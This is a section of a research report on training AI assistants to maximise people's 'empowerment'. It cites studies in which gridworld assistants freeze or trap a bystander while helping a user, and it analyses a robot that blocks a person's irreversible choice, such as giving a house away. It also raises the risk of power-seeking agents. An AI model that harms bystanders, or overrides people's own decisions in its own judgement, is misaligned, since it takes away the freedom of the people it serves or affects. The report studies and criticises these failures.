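*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. The researchers trained an assistant to continue a program only while the next part was predictable, so that it would write the routine parts and leave decisions to the programmer. In a study of 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more than an untrained version that made suggestions of up to 20 tokens (word fragments). Participants accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained version's.

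The method uses a rough upper limit on effective empowerment and looks only one step ahead. In the model behind it, the programmer can choose to finish, which leads to an absorbing state. The assistant has no reason to prevent this, because it doesn't count the options the programmer would have later. The study is good evidence that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but it can't show whether a more far-sighted assistant would let them finish. Ellis and colleagues also warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent.

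Helping one person can also take options away from another. Yang and colleagues trained assistants on 400 random five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander and movable boxes. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximised user's empowerment | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant inferred user's goal |
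|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of grids | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander, perhaps because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant already modeled those movements as random, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

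Some of the harm was hard to undo. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it, because freeing the bystander never helped the user. A side-effect penalty that compares outcomes with doing nothing would not have changed this, since the bystander would also have stayed trapped if the assistant had done nothing.

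Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 grids where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new objective increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward.

Heitzig and Potham propose giving extra weight to those with the least power. If eight people have 1 bit of power each and their formula is set to ξ = 3, no gain to the other seven can make up for taking away one person's only bit. This would protect a bystander with few options, but it would sometimes mean refusing large benefits to many people.

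### When a person wants something irreversible

People often have good reasons to give up options, and an assistant that counts a person's options may obstruct such a choice. In another example made up for this report, a person can do any of four things at each step, one of which is to give their house to their children. After the gift, they will have only two options per step. The assistant can prevent the gift, which would leave the person three options at every step. The assistant adds up the person's empowerment over time with a discount factor of 0.99.

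The robot lets the person keep the option of giving the house away only if they won't use it. If the person will never give the house away, leaving the option open is worth 200 bits and blocking it is worth 158, so the robot leaves it open. If the person intends to give the house away immediately, leaving the option open is worth only 101 bits, so the robot blocks it.

A robot that counted only the person's present options would not block the gift, because blocking it would leave the person with three options instead of four. But it would have no reason to prevent an accident that would later take away most of the person's options.

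*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, puts people's own values at the centre of empowerment. It warns that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for theirs risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. By this standard, blocking the gift could disempower the owner even though it preserves more options.

Heitzig and Potham argue that their robot would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible but would eventually obey, because if it never did, the person couldn't attain a goal that requires the irreversible action. In their model, a person chooses between two orders and makes a mistake 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is, by their formula, 0.89 if the robot obeys immediately and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking a second time lowers the chance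 slightly because it adds delay and more chances for error.

This is a good argument for checking before an irreversible step, but it doesn't show that the robot would always obey. The model assumes that the robot doesn't care about the person's later power, and lets it choose only how many confirmations to require, not whether to refuse. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that does care to provide the means of self-harm only if it believes the person probably won't use them that way, which is the same pattern as with the house.

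They also suggest a compromise: the robot gradually learns which goals a person actually has and gives those more weight. It could then help with the gift because the owner wants it. But the robot would have to infer what people want, which the approach was designed to avoid, and a wrong inference could lead it to help with something the person can't undo.
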